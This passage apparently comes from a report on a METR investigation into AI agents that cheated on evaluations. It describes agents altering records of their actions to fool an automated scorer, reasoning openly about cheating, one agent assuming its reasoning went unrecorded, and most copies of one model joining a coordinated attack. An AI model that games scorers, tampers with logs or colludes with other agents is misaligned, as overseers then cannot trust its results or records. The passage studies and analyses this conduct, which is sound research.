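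Another pair of rival goals is deceiving the automated scorer and deceiving people. Many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, and whenever METR saw them explain why, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. In their reasoning, they also wrote quite openly about cheating, which agents hiding from people should have avoided. But at least one agent seems to have thought that nobody was recording its reasoning. If that belief was common, the openness is weak evidence about whom the agents wanted to deceive. Researchers could tell agents that people read their reasoning and see whether they become more guarded.

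The labels are also uncertain. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could have made some motives look more benign than they were. An agent's stated reason also comes from the same policy as its action, and may not be what caused the action.

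Most of the attackers were copies of a single research model, but its copies did not all behave alike. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some time before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another, which was probably taking part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling the plan social engineering. Any goal attributed to the model therefore has to allow for different choices by its copies, and a goal attributed to most of the copies has to include some limits on what they would do.

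METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains most of their conduct, copies of the model working alone on impossible tasks should still look for ways to cheat but should be much less likely to take risks that could only benefit somebody else. If the agents were mainly after a passing score, giving them solvable tasks should reduce the cheating even when they can talk to each other.
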